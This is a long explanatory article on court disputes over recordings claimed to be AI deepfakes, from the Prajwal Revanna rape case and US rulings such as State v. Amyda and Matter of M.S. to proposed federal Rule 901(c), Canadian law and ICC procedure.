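The 40-member investigation team produced a charge sheet that Outlook India's *How Prajwal Revanna’s Conviction Was A Turning Point In Karnataka’s Fight* puts at about 1,800 pages and The News Minute's *Prajwal Revanna convicted of rape in the first case* puts at 1,625. The charge sheet drew on 26 witnesses, 180 documents, more than 2,000 photographs and 50 videos. The case took just over 14 months from the police complaint to the sentence. Rape trials in Karnataka take about 900 days on average, according to Open Magazine's *Life sentence for Prajwal Revanna in first-of-its-kind rape trial*.

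Little of this work was a response to the claim that the videos were "morphed". The team would have needed the body photographs, the rooms and the phone records anyway, because the video didn't show the man's face. The denial added only a test for editing and perhaps some of the work on where the files came from. An abuser who keeps his face out of the frame can be hard to identify even if he never claims the video is fake.

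The harm to the survivor began long before the trial. She had borrowed ₹50,000 from Revanna's family and stayed in the job to repay it, telling nobody about the rapes, according to Newslaundry (2025). When the clips spread, Revanna's mother allegedly had her taken to a family farm, out of the investigators' reach. The survivor's son reported an abduction, and Revanna's father spent ten days in jail. That case was still pending when the court convicted Revanna. At the sentencing, a prosecutor said the survivor had tried to take her own life after people began sharing the videos, Open Magazine reported. She then went through several sessions of cross-examination in the first of four cases.

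### Seventy women and five complainants

Investigators identified more than 70 women in the clips. Five women came forward, including a mother and daughter, and their complaints led to three rape cases and one sexual harassment case. Appearing in a clip does not prove that a woman was assaulted, and no court has ruled on most of them. The police kept helplines open and tried to persuade more women to complain, but hardly any did.

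Accounts from Hassan point to stigma and fear, rather than the denial, as the reason women stayed silent. Outlook India says most of them did so "fearing stigma". According to ThePrint, women who appeared in the clips, some of them government officials, left town overnight, and some tried to take their own lives. They had to hide because people believed the clips. If the whole district had believed the videos were morphed, the women would have had less to fear from their neighbours, but Revanna would also have been more likely to escape punishment.

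The woman in her 60s is the clearest example. The prosecution said that Revanna had threatened to send the video to her family if she reported him, and that she feared for her unmarried daughter's future. The threat worked for four years because the video was genuine. Once the clip became public, he could no longer threaten her with it. She filed a complaint only after that, with her family's support.

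Fear of the Revannas mattered too. ThePrint reported that at least three of the women who complained had moved to Bengaluru, where they worked in hostels and could not go home because of alleged threats. Others in Hassan could see what had happened to them after they complained. Most of these accounts come from prosecutors, reporters and Roopa Hassan, an activist who has counselled some of the women. The accounts are less likely to include women who stayed silent because they expected nobody to believe them, so disbelief may matter more than the accounts suggest.

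Staying silent can also hurt a survivor's case in court. A trial court discharged Revanna's father in a sexual harassment case because the complaint came after an unexplained delay of four years. *Karnataka government moves Supreme Court challenging HD Revanna's discharge* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the state appealed and that India's Supreme Court agreed in July 2026 to hear from the other side. Luthra likewise used the survivor's three years of silence against her, although the accused had the video during that time and she did not.

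The trials also affected the women who did not complain. When Revanna asked for the digital evidence, the High Court let him examine only the material about the woman who had accused him in that case. It refused to "allow invasion of" the other women's privacy, according to Bar and Bench's *Law cannot be bent for you*. This limits what the defence can check, but a broader order would have given Revanna another copy of every recording.

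Roopa Hassan said most of the victims wanted the people who distributed the videos to face justice. She told ThePrint that "many had forgotten about those horrors" until the videos forced them into exile. Without the leak there might have been no case against Revanna, but the leakers exposed the women without asking them. In March 2026 investigators charged 39 people over the leak, including people linked to both of India's largest parties. That case grew out of the polling agent's complaint that the clips were morphed, so a false denial led to charges against people who had spread genuine recordings. The agent objected that investigators had left out influential names.

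### The appeal and the remaining cases

Revanna has challenged the conviction and the sentence. His lawyers argue that the case is political revenge and that the prosecution never established the chain of custody, the record of who held each piece of evidence and when. In December 2025 the High Court refused to suspend the sentence or grant bail. Deccan Herald's *Prajwal Revanna to remain in jail* reported that the court left the alleged gaps in the evidence for the final hearing, scheduled for 12 January 2026.

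The first conviction does not authenticate the videos in the other cases. On 31 July 2026 the High Court told a trial court to consider Revanna's objections to a USB drive that prosecutors wanted to enter as an exhibit in a rape case (Prasad 2026, *Karnataka High Court Directs Trial Court To Consider Prajwal Revanna's Objections*). Body matching will not always be possible. The News Minute's *The evidence trail in the Prajwal Revanna sexual assault case* reports that investigators used it in two of the cases, but that the video in another was too brief.

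Pressure on witnesses has also continued. In August 2026 a key witness reported threatening calls, and the court ordered an inquiry and protection for her (Hindustan Times, *Prajwal Revanna case*, 2026). The next month a court sent Revanna to police custody for two days over a mobile phone that officers had allegedly found in his prison cell (James, *Prajwal Revanna Sent To 2-Day Police Custody Over Recovery Of Mobile Phone*, 2026). On 31 October 2026, two and a half years after the clips appeared in Hassan, IANS's *K'taka* (2026) still described the conviction as under challenge and the other cases as pending.

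## State v. Amyda and other court cases where a recording was called a deepfake

The case against Revanna took a 40-member team, several doctors and a DNA match. Police in Iowa had much less to work with in State v. Amyda. A woman brought them a video she had received of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and the distinctive tattoo on the abuser's hand, and identified him as Max Amyda. Police never found the device that recorded the video and could not establish the file's history. Prosecutors charged Amyda with third-degree sexual abuse, and the defence argued that AI might have made the video.

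A jury convicted Amyda, and the Iowa Court of Appeals upheld the conviction. The Iowa Supreme Court also upheld it on 9 October 2026, in *State v. Amyda*. The decision was unanimous, according to LexBlog's *Nyemaster Goode*, which lists an Iowa law firm's posts about the state's appeals.

### Why her identification was enough

The defence first tried to keep the video from the jury, arguing that prosecutors could not authenticate it without a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. Prosecutors were unlikely to find such a witness, since the victim was asleep and the abuser was not going to testify for them. The court rejected the argument, according to the lawyer Brown (2026) in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*. Iowa's rule lets a party authenticate a recording with circumstantial evidence, including its distinctive features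 and the circumstances around it.

The threshold for admitting a video is also low. The judge asks only whether a reasonable person could find that it is what the prosecution says it is. The woman could say whose room, clothes, body and hand were in the picture. Identifying Revanna from his body took dermatologists and court-approved photographs, but the woman in this case already knew the tattoo. Her testimony did not rule out a forgery by someone who had pictures of the room and the hand, but the prosecution did not have to rule that out at this stage.

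The defence's other argument relied on the best-evidence rule, which favours originals over copies. Iowa courts accept a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or admitting the copy would be unfair. The defence said deepfakes raised such a question and cited well-known examples, but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court acknowledged the danger of convincing fakes but held that speculation was not enough.

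A genuine question about authenticity has to concern the file in dispute. An odd cut in the video, an alibi or an expert's finding might raise one. If publicity about deepfakes were enough, any copy could be excluded, because that publicity applies equally to every recording. Victims would suffer most, because they often have only a copy, and an abuser who got rid of his phone would have destroyed the original, the one file that could settle the question.

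US courts reasoned this way before AI fakes were a common worry. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to stop the defence from demonstrating how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing linked the demonstration to Peterson's own messages.

The Iowa Court of Appeals also gave a weaker reason. It wrote that "bare conjecture is not enough" and that nothing about the video gave "even the slightest hint that it is an artificial creation", in a passage reproduced by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes evidence rules for US federal courts. This reason is weaker because a good fake would give no hint either. But the appeal has a 2024 case number, so the video is older than today's best generators, and the lack of visible signs of fakery is better evidence that it is real than it would be for a video made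 this year.

The lower appeals court treated the deepfake claim as a question of weight, so the defence could still put it to the jury after the video was admitted. The defence did so without any evidence for the claim, and the jury convicted Amyda. In a criminal trial, making this argument to the jury may help a defendant more than trying to exclude the video, because the defendant needs only a reasonable doubt and a single juror who thinks "it could be AI" can prevent a conviction.

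### Musk's interview and the Capitol riot

Few people had seen the Iowa video before the dispute, but deepfake defences have also appeared in cases where the footage was already public. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California with its driver-assistance system switched on. His family sued, and their lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about his public claims about the system, including one in a 2016 conference interview that Tesla's cars could already drive more safely than a person.

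Tesla's lawyers opposed this, saying that Musk could not recall the details of the statements and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of many deepfakes. They said he could not vouch for the interview, but they did not say it was fake.

Judge Evette Pennypacker called Tesla's argument "deeply troubling" in a tentative ruling in April 2023. She wrote that Tesla's reasoning would let Musk and other famous people say whatever they liked in public and then avoid responsibility because a recording of it might be a deepfake. She proposed that Musk answer questions for up to three hours. The denial made the family argue over an interview that an audience had watched live. Tesla settled with the family a year after the ruling, shortly before trial.

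Guy Reffitt was the first person to stand trial over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In *United States v. Reffitt* his lawyer suggested to the jury that images of him might be deepfakes. Prosecutors had much other evidence, including testimony from Reffitt's son, who had secretly recorded him talking about the attack. The jury convicted Reffitt on all five counts in March 2022. He was serving a sentence of about seven years when President Trump pardoned the rioters in 2025, a decision unrelated to doubts about the video.

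Independent witnesses could contradict both denials. Musk had spoken in front of an audience, and thousands of people had been at the Capitol, many of them filming.

### The New York ruling

On 17 February 2026, New York's highest court excluded three videos in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)* because nobody had properly authenticated them. Chief Judge Wilson (2026) wrote for four of the seven judges. The videos, with timestamps from the summer of 2019, appeared to show a woman's live-in boyfriend sexually abusing her 14-year-old daughter. A county agency had accused the mother of failing to protect the girl, and the family court had agreed.

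FBI agents found the clips on the computer of a man suspected of trading child abuse images, who said he had hacked into a home security camera and saved parts of what he saw. He was not under oath when he spoke to the agents, and he never testified. The recording dates were about two and a half years before the search of his computer. Police traced the household partly through details in a screenshot he had kept, and the mother identified her boyfriend and daughter in stills. The couch, painting, lamp and blanket in the house matched those in the clips, as did objects from the couple's bedroom.

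At the hearing, the boyfriend's lawyer objected that the county could not show the clips were unaltered, and the mother's lawyer said they might have been "heavily altered". Nobody at the hearing used the word "deepfake". The mother first argued on appeal that the scenes of abuse could have been fabricated and set in a real room.

The majority relied on *People v. Patterson*, a 1999 robbery case in which the same court had found a police officer's testimony about a grocery store's layout insufficient to authenticate its surveillance tape. Under *Patterson*, a video must be authenticated by a witness who saw the events, by someone who ran the equipment, or by testimony that the video accurately represents what was in front of the camera. Wilson thought the county's evidence was weaker than the evidence in *Patterson*. The store owner had handed over his own unaltered tape within two weeks,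 whereas the hacker, who was facing prosecution, had cut his clips from a longer feed that no one recovered. Wilson added that deepfakes had made matching the details of a room "a more suspect form of authentication" because forgers build on footage of real places.

An FBI agent had testified that he saw no sign of tampering. The majority gave this little weight because the county never asked him whether he had looked for tampering, what tools he had used or what training he had. The majority accepted that he might have had good answers to these ordinary questions, so the county may have lost the case because it did not question him for another ten minutes. The county also did not try to get a sworn statement from the hacker.

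The three dissenting judges thought the majority had adopted a theory without evidence. Judge Singas argued that a forger would have had to guess which objects the boyfriend kept in a locked bedroom that had no camera, imitate both voices, and include a remark about the girl getting a shot in a clip dated shortly after she had been vaccinated. Singas said no software could have done this convincingly in 2019 or 2022. The majority answered that face-swapping tools had been widely available since 2017 and that, in any case, the likelihood of forgery was irrelevant.

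Singas has the better argument about the technology. A face-swapping tool changes who appears in an existing video, but it does not invent an event in a particular living room, with matching voices and objects. The details she cites also come from outside the clips, where a forger had no control. But the majority was deciding whether the party offering the videos had authenticated them as the rules require. Wilson wrote that failing to authenticate evidence did not mean it was false, and that the clips might have been authenticated in another way.

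If the clips were genuine, the court dismissed a case about real abuse, and if they were false, the state had broken up a family over them. When interviewed, the girl had denied any abuse in whispers and tears, and the family court had taken her manner as a sign of fear. Both children had asked to return to their mother, who by then had completed a parenting class and moved out of the boyfriend's home. The daughter aged out of foster care at 18, and her brother was still there at 16 when the ruling came. The family court had ordered the videos destroyed in August 2024, while the mother was seeking a further appeal, so nobody can now test that copy.

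Judge Troutman, also dissenting, asked who would supply the experts that agencies would now need. She cited a 2020 estimate that only a handful of experts were qualified to assess alleged deepfake videos, at fees most child protection agencies could not afford. Singas raised the reverse case, in which a defendant has a video that proves an alibi. If prosecutors called it a deepfake, the defendant might have to pay an expert or give up the right to remain silent.

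Lawyers immediately saw the ruling as an opportunity to challenge recordings. *In Deepfake Era, NY High Court Probes Evidence Standards* (Daley, 2026) reports that defence lawyers called it a "clarion call" for verification. The law firm Pryor Cashman titled its article *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments to Challenge Admission*. These reactions don't show that New York judges now exclude more videos, but a party with a weak case has a better reason to object there than in Iowa.

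The Iowa and New York decisions are partly compatible, because the person in the Iowa video testified to what she recognised, while in New York neither the girl nor anyone else in the household testified. But the New York clips had more supporting detail than Amyda's, and an Iowa court would probably have admitted them and left the judge to weigh the hacker's role.

### What it takes to answer a weak claim

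The federal committee's papers describe several recent cases in which a court rejected a deepfake claim, but only after some effort. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man who had sued a casino after a scuffle with its security guards said that police and casino footage contained words he had never spoken. His evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance video. A police systems administrator swore that the department could not add anything to its footage, the casino's owner paid for a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the recordings privately. The man had no answer to this evidence, and the court rejected his claim.

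Daniel Capra, the law professor who writes the committee's memos, remarked on how much effort the dismissal took. A casino company can afford that work. If the man had had the recording and the casino had called it fake, he would have needed his own analyst.

The court in *Burnley v. Valentin* held a hearing over a recorded phone call. One side wanted to enforce a settlement agreement and said the voice on the call was the defendant's. The defendant said it was a deepfake. A witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it, and the judge accepted the identification. This was an easy way to settle the dispute, but a risky one if the denial was true. Capra objected that a cloned voice can fool people who know the speaker. In the Czech test, some clones fooled even the professional examiner, so identification by an acquaintance offers little protection to someone who never made the call.

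A defendant named Martinez said that wiretap recordings in his case were altered or AI-made, and he asked to inspect the original recording equipment to prove it. The judge refused, reasoning that the government could authenticate the recordings and that Martinez could take his argument to the jury. If the recordings were genuine, the ruling spared the government a pointless inspection. But if a court won't listen to a defendant without evidence of fabrication, and he needs the court's help to get that evidence, he may be unable to prove his claim even if it is true.

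Falsely telling a jury that a recording is fake can backfire. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), the defence lawyer told jurors without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the defendant won. The judge then reversed the judgment, citing the rule that lawyers may not make comments so unsupported by the evidence that they affect the integrity of a trial. The plaintiff regained the chance to win, but only after going through one trial.

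### A fake that a judge noticed

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), the party offering the recordings lied. People suing a property company in California submitted videos in which a witness, Geri Haas, appeared to support their case. The judge compared them with another video of Haas and concluded they were deepfakes, because the accent, pauses and gestures were different, the voice was flat and the mouth did not match the words. A still image supposedly from a doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

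The judge dismissed the whole case as a punishment and a warning to others. Several other exhibits also looked suspicious, but the judge wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. Capra called the videos "one of the worst deepfakes ever". The judge caught them by eye because they were crude and a genuine video of the same woman was available for comparison. Neither will be true of a careful forgery, and ordinary litigants can now make much better videos than these.

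Victims of deepfakes also go to court as plaintiffs. In a submission to the federal committee, the law professor Delfino (2025) cites a 2021 case in which a plaintiff said an intimate image was a deepfake and asked a court for information from a social media platform to support a defamation claim. Such a plaintiff has to find the forger as well as show that the image is fake.

### The 2 percent figure

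People who think the problem is overstated can cite a survey in which only 2% of responding federal judges had encountered a deepfake challenge. The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the US federal courts, conducted it for the rules committee. On 15 January 2026 it invited every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge, along with judges of two specialised courts, to answer questions about challenges to videos, photographs and audio. The survey closed two weeks later with 931 responses, a 45% response rate.

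Of the 929 judges who answered the main question, 15 (1.6%) said that a party in one of their cases had challenged an item as a deepfake. This percentage does not directly measure the share of cases with such challenges. Ten of the 15 had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. If the judges who did not respond had similar experience, all federal judges together would have seen about 50 to 60 challenges in those two years, which is very few for a court system of this size. The true number may be even lower, because judges who had seen a challenge may have been more willing to reply.

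The survey cannot show how often these challenges succeed, because only four judges supplied enough detail for the researchers to find the case. In one, the expert report supporting the challenge arrived too late, so the court never reached the merits. Another dispute concerned a zoomed-in clip and did not involve AI. In a third, the researchers found no record of the argument, which suggests that some of these disputes are raised and resolved without appearing in the case file.

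The fourth case came from Texas. An informant gave federal authorities false audiovisual evidence, and prosecutors used it to indict an innocent person. They later had the case dismissed without explaining why. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the truth came out at the sentencing in January 2026. The researchers call the evidence false and do not say that AI made it.

Lars Daniel, who writes about digital forensics for Forbes, does call it a deepfake. Whether or not he is right, his article, reposted by BitcoinEthereumNews as *A Confidential Informant’s Deepfake Indicted An Innocent Person*, correctly points out that the survey counts challenges, so it leaves out every fabrication that nobody challenged. The accused in Texas did not have the file when a challenge would have mattered. The survey also leaves out genuine recordings that their owners never brought to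 court because they expected a denial they could not afford to answer.

The survey is also limited to federal courts. State courts handle most American criminal and family cases, and the Iowa, New York, Tesla and Mendones disputes all arose there. Rape and child abuse cases, where a recording may be the only evidence besides the victim's word, seldom reach a federal judge.

Of the 905 judges who had never met a challenge and answered the question, 82% said they would want some initial showing before looking into one. Among those who described the showing, 42% wanted minimal evidence, such as a sworn statement, 35% wanted a reasoned argument, and very few wanted an expert. But of the 17 judges who answered the same question about real challenges, 9 had required no showing. Judges may intend to dismiss an unsupported claim but find it easier to check the recording when someone makes one. The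 committee is considering whether to write a requirement for an initial showing into the federal rules.

### Who gains in court

No one has counted how often deepfake defences succeed in the United States. Among the cases here, claims with little or no supporting evidence failed in *Amyda*, *Reffitt*, *DeMissie* and *Burnley*, and Tesla's failed to stop the questioning of Musk. The New York mother won, and the defendant in *Lee* won only until the judge stepped in. These cases are not representative, because cases that settle or end in an acquittal rarely produce a written ruling. They still suggest that an American party who merely says "it could be AI" usually loses the argument.

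A deepfake challenge can be expensive to answer, even though losing one costs the challenger little. According to Daniel, parties already use that expense as leverage in settlement talks. A person with a genuine recording and a modest claim may rationally accept less money rather than pay an analyst to prove the recording is real, even when everyone involved already knows it is.

Courts also penalize fake evidence more heavily than failed deepfake claims. The plaintiffs in *Mendones* lost their entire case for offering fakes, while most of the parties whose deepfake claims failed lost only that argument. There is a good reason for this in criminal cases, since punishing defendants for contesting evidence would deter those who are right. The reason is weaker in civil cases, and *Lee* shows that judges already have some power to act.

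A party that controls the recording system and can afford an analyst, like the casino, is best placed to rebut a claim that a recording is a deepfake. Amyda's accuser had neither advantage, but she could testify, and she recognized her own room and his hand. The New York ruling leaves much less recourse for a child who is too frightened to speak and whose case depends on someone else's file.

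## Proposed evidence rules: who must prove that a recording is real

The committee that drafts evidence rules for the US federal courts has written a rule for these disputes but has not adopted it. Under proposed Rule 901(c), a party who says that AI fabricated a recording would first have to produce some evidence of that. If they did, the party offering the recording would have to persuade the judge that it is probably genuine. The draft is meant to stop easy false denials without shutting out true ones. Its success would depend largely on what judges accept as evidence of fabrication.

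### What a judge asks today

The current federal rule, Rule 901(a), sets the same low threshold that let the Iowa jury see the video in *Amyda*. The judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably conclude that the recording is probably what the party offering it says it is.

Furman (2026), the committee's chair, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that on most other questions of admissibility the judge herself must find the necessary fact more likely than not. If a judge puts the chance that a recording is genuine at 40%, today she should still let the jury hear it, provided that reasonable jurors could find it genuine. If the more-likely-than-not standard applied to recordings, she would have to exclude it.

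### The two steps of Rule 901(c)

The draft applies when a party claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item of evidence. That party must first present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". The other side already has to meet the same low standard for authenticity, so a judge who doubts the claim could still find the evidence sufficient. But according to the draft's explanatory note, a "broad claim" of a deepfake is not enough, because a party should not have to begin by proving that every recording it offers is real.

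If the challenger gets past this step, the judge may admit the item only if the party offering it shows that it is "more likely than not authentic". The note gives two reasons for the higher standard: anyone can now make a deepfake with little effort or money, and jurors find fakes harder to detect. Testimony from a knowledgeable witness would not ordinarily be enough, since that person may be honestly fooled by a deepfake. For example, testimony from a colleague who recognises the voice on a call would satisfy present law but probably not this second step.

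The challenger would also have to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court excuses it. The rule would cover items that need no witness today, such as newspapers. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a September 2026 version with an exception for a party who offers a deepfake to prove that it is one. Even if a recording passed both steps, the challenger could still dispute it in front of the jury.

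Nothing would change for most recordings, because nobody challenges them or the challenger has no evidence. The ruling would change only where the challenger has some evidence and the judge, after hearing both sides, is not persuaded that the recording is genuine. The judge who put the chance that it was genuine at 40% would now exclude it, while a judge who put it at 60% would still admit it. But many more parties would have to prepare for a hearing, which costs money whatever the judge decides.

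### One voicemail under three rules

Suppose a home-care worker has a voicemail in which her supervisor tells her to lie to a federal wage inspector or lose her job. She sues the company for unpaid overtime, and a federal prosecutor charges the supervisor with witness tampering. The supervisor says software imitated his voice, and the company says the same in the civil case. The table compares present law, Rule 901(c) and a stricter rule that would require expert proof of every recording.

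| Rule | Worker offering the voicemail | Prosecutor offering it | Company denying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Testify that it reached her phone and that she knows the voice | Call her to testify to the same things | Object without evidence and probably lose, then find some basis for arguing fabrication to the jury |
| Rule 901(c) | The same, unless the company produces evidence of fabrication; then persuade the judge that it is probably genuine | The same, with investigators and a laboratory to help | Give notice before trial and produce evidence of fabrication |
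| Expert proof for every file | Hire an expert, even if nobody disputes the voicemail | Send every recording in every case to a laboratory | Nothing |

Under Rule 901(c), the worker's position would depend on what the company could find, such as an analyst's report or phone system logs that show no call at that hour. If the judge accepted this as evidence of fabrication, the worker's recognition of the voice would probably not be enough to prove the recording is real. She could hand over her phone, ask the court to order the phone company to produce its record of the call, and look for colleagues who received similar messages. A lawyer would know to do this, but many people with small claims don't have one. The prosecutor would have to prove the same thing but has agents to gather the records.

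The expert rule would be worse for her. She would have to pay for an analysis that might cost more than her unpaid wages, and the expert might not be able to help, since some commercial clones fooled the Czech examiner. Without an expert, the court would exclude the voicemail even if the supervisor never claimed it was a deepfake.

But suppose instead that the company plays a forged voicemail in which the worker seems to threaten her supervisor. Under present law, the supervisor need only testify that he recognises her voice, and she then has to persuade the jury that she never left the message. Under proposed Rule 901(c) she might keep it out, but she would first have to find evidence that it was forged, and the company holds the file. The expert rule would protect her best, because the company would have to pay for the expert. No one rule favours poor litigants in both situations, because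 a low threshold that helps them admit a genuine recording also makes it easier to admit a forgery against them.

### Evidence that a recording is fake

In a memo of 15 September 2026 that Brinsa summarises, the law professor Daniel Capra proposed listing eight facts that could support a challenger's first showing: missing or odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits or traces of compression, a copy offered without the original, gaps in the chain of custody that gave someone a chance to tamper, glitches in the sound or its synchronisation, the offering party's known use of generative AI tools, and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. Brinsa points out that a person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the recording itself.

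Several of these facts are common in genuine recordings that people have copied or forwarded. A fact is useful only if it is more common among fakes than among genuine recordings shared in the same way. If 90% of genuine forwarded clips lack metadata and 95% of fake ones do, a judge learns almost nothing from missing metadata. She learns much more from a call log that contradicts the voicemail. The Iowa video had no known original and no recorded history, so under a generous reading of the list, prosecutors could have had to meet the higher standard in *Amyda*. The woman's recognition of the tattoo, the room and her own body might still have met it, but she would have had to persuade a judge before the jury heard her.

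The supervisor could also swear that he never left the message. A jury could believe him, so his oath is arguably evidence sufficient to support a finding. Many of the federal judges who answered the survey on deepfake challenges said they would accept as little as a sworn statement. If that is enough, a liar could get past the first step by signing a false statement and risking a perjury charge. A stricter judge might say that the oath shows at most that the voice is not his, and that he still needs evidence that software made it.

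That stricter reading would hurt honest people. Someone who knows only that she never said the words cannot tell whether the forger used a voice generator, spliced old recordings or hired a mimic, and only the voice generator would trigger the higher standard. The committee planned to ask experts whether the rule should cover all AI or just generative AI, but neither version would cover ordinary splicing.

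Two AI companies have told the committee that technical tests will not settle these disputes. At its meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. She added that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to verify content. Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, said people cannot tell recent models' output from authentic material. Press reports such as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) focused on the companies' warning, but the panel also included academic specialists in detection, among them Hany Farid of Dartmouth.

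Both speakers have worked on labelling AI media, and their companies may benefit if courts come to rely on labels. But their warning also counts against the products their companies sell, and Brinsa takes it as honest. Anderson's remark was a prediction about images, and audio detectors currently do much better, at least on clean test files. If she is right, a rule requiring expert proof would exclude genuine recordings because no expert could vouch for them. Rule 901(c) could still work, but judges would decide the second step mainly on where the file came from and whether other evidence supports it. A person denying a perfect forgery would find no evidence in the file that it was fake.

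### Whether to adopt the rule now

William Matthewman, chief US magistrate judge in southern Florida and a former police officer and defence lawyer, wants new rules soon. In *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*, he argues that the drafters of the present rule had handwritten letters and similar evidence in mind. He too would move the burden in two steps. The challenger would first need something like reasonable suspicion or probable cause, the standards police must meet to stop or arrest someone. The other side would then have to prove on the balance of probabilities that the recording is real. He expects the challenger to need an expert or a direct witness, which would be harder on a poor litigant than Capra's list.

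Matthewman also wants the parties to be able to demand each other's metadata, hash values and software logs. The committee's draft contains no such right, so a person facing a forgery would have the same problem as Martinez, the defendant who could not inspect the wiretap equipment.

The scholar Riana Pfefferkorn has warned against technological panic. In *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom* (2020), she argued that courts already have authentication requirements, expert witnesses, cross-examination and the power to punish misconduct. Later cases give her some support. A judge caught the *Mendones* fakes without a new rule, and another reversed a verdict won through a baseless claim of fabrication. Existing tools are slow and expensive, but a hearing under Rule 901(c) would be too.

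Supporters of a new rule often cite the Texas indictment based on an informant's fabricated evidence. Brinsa uses it to argue against waiting for more wrongful indictments. But Rule 901(c) would not have helped that defendant, because it applies only when somebody challenges the evidence. The case better supports giving defendants early access to original files.

The committee has repeatedly chosen to wait. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* reports that in 2025 members decided not to publish the draft for comment but to keep it available in case problems appeared. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists it as "prepared, but not approved". In May 2026 the committee concluded that an amendment was not warranted for now, citing the scarcity of cases and the 15 judges in its survey who had encountered a challenge. According to Brinsa,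 Judge Furman said that getting the rule right was worth a year's delay.

The October meeting was to hear from technologists and lawyers on whether the rule is necessary now, later or at all. In a letter titled *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporations and their defence lawyers, asked whether such rules would stay workable for litigants and companies as the technology changes. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

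Keeping a finished draft in reserve would save less time than the committee's plan implies. A federal rule normally needs public comment, approval by the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and a waiting period in which Congress can reject it. These steps usually take about two years after the committee agrees on a text. The rule would then bind only federal courts, so it would not cover most family cases, which a Virginia state judge called a hotbed for fabricated images, according to Brinsa.

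### Keeping a false denial from the jury

A challenger who fails or skips the first step may still want to tell the jury that nobody can trust a recording any more. The note to Rule 901(c) leaves that argument to existing law and cites *Peterson* and *Lee* as examples of how judges can handle it.

Matthewman would have parties raise the issue before trial. In his example, a plaintiff sues over a fall, but a security video shows her faking it. With no evidence, her lawyer tells the jurors that the defendant could easily have altered the video. Matthewman argues that the defendant should ask the judge in advance to forbid this, because by the time anyone objects in court, the jurors have heard it. If the challenger has a real basis, such as a gap in the chain of custody, Matthewman would allow the argument and let the judge give the jury a cautionary instruction.

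He cites *United States v. Whitehead*, a 2024 fraud case in New York, as an example of a legitimate dispute. An FBI agent admitted under cross-examination that he could not confirm whether anyone had altered recordings of the defendant's calls before the bureau received them. The defence suggested that they might be deepfakes. The jury convicted, and the judge ruled that the jurors could reasonably accept the recordings. Rule 901(c) would probably not have changed the outcome, because the agent's ignorance is not evidence of fabrication, and the defence could still have questioned him about it.

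A jury instruction about deepfakes could itself do harm. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment with a genuine confession, a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered viewers' confidence in the man's guilt. Jurors may likewise become more doubtful when a judge mentions deepfakes, even to warn them against a baseless claim. A pretrial order that keeps the claim out avoids that risk, but a judge who used such orders too freely in criminal trials would prevent defendants from questioning the prosecution's evidence.

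### Canada's presumption for electronic records

Canadian law makes it even easier to get a recording before the court. Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules*, reports that the Canada Evidence Act, which has had provisions on electronic evidence since 2000, presumes that such evidence is authentic and accurate if the system that stored it was working properly at the time. The litigator Kelly Friedman told Mach that many deepfakes could easily meet that standard. She said a court first asks whether an item is technically a photograph, and if so admits it and later decides how much weight to give it.

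This presumption would help the home-care worker. Her phone worked, so the court would admit the voicemail, and the supervisor would have to argue that it deserved little weight. Someone facing a forgery would do badly, because the test concerns how reliably the phone stores files, and a fake saved on a working phone would pass it too.

Emily Hazlett, a partner at a large Canadian law firm, said that the country has had few deepfake cases. Most have been criminal cases in which someone claimed that credible evidence was fabricated. No Canadian civil court has published a ruling on an attempt to use a deepfake as evidence. Hazlett called this "false comfort", since a successful deepfake goes undetected.

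### The International Criminal Court and the right not to rebut

At the International Criminal Court (ICC), judges decide both which evidence to consider and whether the accused is guilty. No panel there has yet ruled on a fully developed claim that evidence was AI-made. Dashti proposes a three-stage procedure for ruling on such claims.

First, whoever offers a recording explains where it came from, how investigators collected and kept it, and any AI processing they know about. The more important the recording, the fuller this account must be. Second, the side that doubts it gives a concrete reason specific to that file, such as inconsistent versions, missing originals or a detector result tied to a particular stretch of audio. A bare screenshot of a detector score would not be enough. Third, the judges respond in proportion to the doubt. They might order the other side to hand over the original,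 hear an expert, look for corroboration, give the recording less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

Dashti tests this on the 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander whom the court's prosecutor accused of executions shown in social media videos. To challenge the videos, Al-Werfalli would have had to identify a specific problem with them, such as unexplained editing. Objecting that such videos can be faked would not have been enough.

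Dashti's plan would require a challenger only to give a reason for doubt, whereas the American draft, Rule 901(c), would require evidence from which a jury could find fabrication. Dashti would also require less when the other side holds the file, and would have judges consider ordering its release before rejecting the objection as too vague. Rule 901(c) would apply the same test to every challenger, including a defendant who has never seen the original.

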